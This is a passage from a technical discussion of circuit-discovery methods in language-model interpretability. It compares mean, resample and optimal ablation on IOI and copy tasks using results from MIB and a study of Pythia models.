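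Li and Janson also compared these circuits with the one that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the manual one. Under the other replacements, circuits smaller than the manual one had 84 to 85% less loss. On Greater-Than, the reductions were 42% under optimal ablation and 70 to 84% under the others. Li and Janson argue that careful manual work should have found most of the important parts, so a test in which the manual circuit scores close to the best is probably the better one.

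That argument would be stronger if training had fewer values to adjust. The constant for each of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLP layers has 768 numbers, so training can adjust about 120,000 values to suit whichever edges remain. The constants are the same on every prompt, so they can't indicate whether the answer is "Mary" or "John", but they can supply everything that IOI prompts have in common. They may also move later layers into a range where a weak circuit works better. Either effect would make an incomplete circuit look good, including the manual one.

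One objection to mean ablation also applies to optimal ablation. In the earlier example with three modules, the best constant for M2 is 0, which makes the model switch to M3. M2 therefore gets an importance of zero, although the intact model relies on it.

### The MIB benchmark

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared search methods on GPT-2 small and three newer models, using tasks that included IOI. Rather than choose one circuit size, they built circuits with between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. At each size they measured what share of the logit difference the circuit recovered, with the fully ablated model at 0 and the intact model at 1. Their distance score is the area between 1 and the curve of this share plotted against circuit size, so 0 is best. Circuits made of randomly chosen edges scored about 0.7.

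They ran plain EAP with three replacements. Dashes mark combinations that they did not run.

| Model and task | Mean | Matched donor | Optimal constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2 2B, IOI | 0.23 | 0.05 | – |
| Llama-3.1 8B, IOI | 0.04 | 0.01 | – |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
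| Llama-3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.18 | 0.18 | – |

Matched donors beat means in ten of the eleven combinations of model and task and tied in the other. But Mueller and colleagues used matched donors to score every circuit, including those found with means or optimal constants. They note that this makes the result expected, since only the search with matched donors used the same replacement as the scoring. Optimal ablation had no clear advantage here, though it did best in Li and Janson's comparison, which scored each circuit with the replacement used to find it. The version in *MIB* was also weaker, because Mueller and colleagues trained the constants beforehand instead of together with the circuit.

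One part of the benchmark avoids this problem. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to do IOI with a circuit they had specified in advance, so they could check whether each search ranked the true edges above the others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, EAP scored 0.78 with means, 0.77 with optimal constants and 0.73 with matched donors. Matched donors came first on GPT-2 but last here, though the differences are small and come from a single model. Two versions of EAP-IG, both with matched donors, scored 0.71 and 0.81 on the same model, so changing how the gradient is averaged mattered more than changing the replacement.

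Exact edge patching, which measures each effect instead of estimating it, had the best score on IOI in GPT-2 small (0.02) but one of the worst in Qwen (0.49). Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly in Qwen because they could not run it on enough examples. They also point out that it tests each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges are removed together.

### Circuits found with donors and tested with means

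*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested circuits under a replacement that the search had not used. The task is to copy a word. Each prompt has 21 tokens: a five-word prefix, a target word, ten other words and the prefix again. The model should then output the target. The matched donor is the same prompt with random words in place of the second copy of the prefix.

The words came from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixture as a control. The paper ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits from different bands had different edges, but this may not mean that the model handles rare and common words differently. When the edges found in only one band's circuit were added to a strict core, the edges that appeared in the circuits for all five conditions, they raised accuracy on the other bands almost as much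 as on their own band.

A small advantage on their own band remained. The table shows this advantage in percentage points of accuracy, for donors and for means over the corrupted prompts at each position.

| Pythia model | Advantage with donors | Advantage with means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70M | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 160M | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 410M | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| 1B | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 1.4B | 2.3 | 4.8 |

The advantage was statistically significant in every model with donors (p ≤ 0.028) but in none with means (p ≥ 0.093). The paper concludes that the advantage appears to result from resampling. The results with means are poor evidence for this, because in the three largest models the advantage was larger with means than with donors, but it also varied more. With zeros, the advantage nearly disappeared, but accuracy in those three models was so close to zero that there was little to compare.

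In a second experiment on subject-verb agreement, the paper warns that a significant result under one replacement and a nonsignificant result under the other don't show that the replacements disagree. One model had a significant advantage with donors but not with means, yet a direct comparison of the two results found no difference that survived correction for multiple tests.

The strict core gives much clearer evidence of a disagreement. With donors, its accuracy was 51% in the 410M model, 42% in the 1B model and 12% in the 1.4B model. With means, it was at most 0.5% in all three. In the two smaller models it still reached 28 to 32%. The complete circuits also did worse with means (14 to 68%) than with donors (42 to 96%).

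This is the opposite of what Miller and colleagues found on IOI, where the published circuit scored higher with means than with donors. The prompts probably explain the difference, though the paper did not test this. The clean prompt and its donor share their first 16 tokens, and later tokens can't affect earlier ones in these models, so the donor's activations at those 16 positions are identical to the clean ones. An ablated edge at those positions still carries the prefix, the target and any link the model has made between them. A mean removes this information because it averages over prompts with different words. With means, the circuit has to do more of the task than it did during the search, and a core that relied on the donors' activations fails.

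ABC donors on IOI don't help the circuit in this way. They contain unrelated names, as do the prompts averaged to compute the means, so both replacements remove the correct name, and the donor also adds other names. Resample ablation can therefore be a harder or easier test than mean ablation, depending on how much of the clean prompt the donor repeats.

### Repeated searches with the same replacement

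ACDC rarely returns the same circuit twice, even with the same replacement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges in both. For the 1.4B model, two searches on fresh samples from the same band overlapped by 0.39 on average, only slightly more than the 0.37 for searches on different bands. For the 70M model, the figures were 0.80 and 0.76. Circuits from repeated searches still did equally well on one another's test prompts.

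To check that its procedure could detect a real difference, the paper trained small transformers on a task in which the first token determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or recall one from a memorized table. Before any search, mean ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

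Low overlap between an IOI circuit found with mean ablation and one found with resample ablation is therefore weak evidence of two mechanisms. The researcher would first have to repeat the search several times with each replacement, at matched circuit sizes, to learn how much the circuits vary when the replacement stays the same. The researcher would then have to test each circuit with the other's replacement. If both circuits pass with both replacements, their different edges are probably interchangeable routes to the same answer. If one fails, as the strict core did, the next step is to examine what the replacement used to find it had been supplying.
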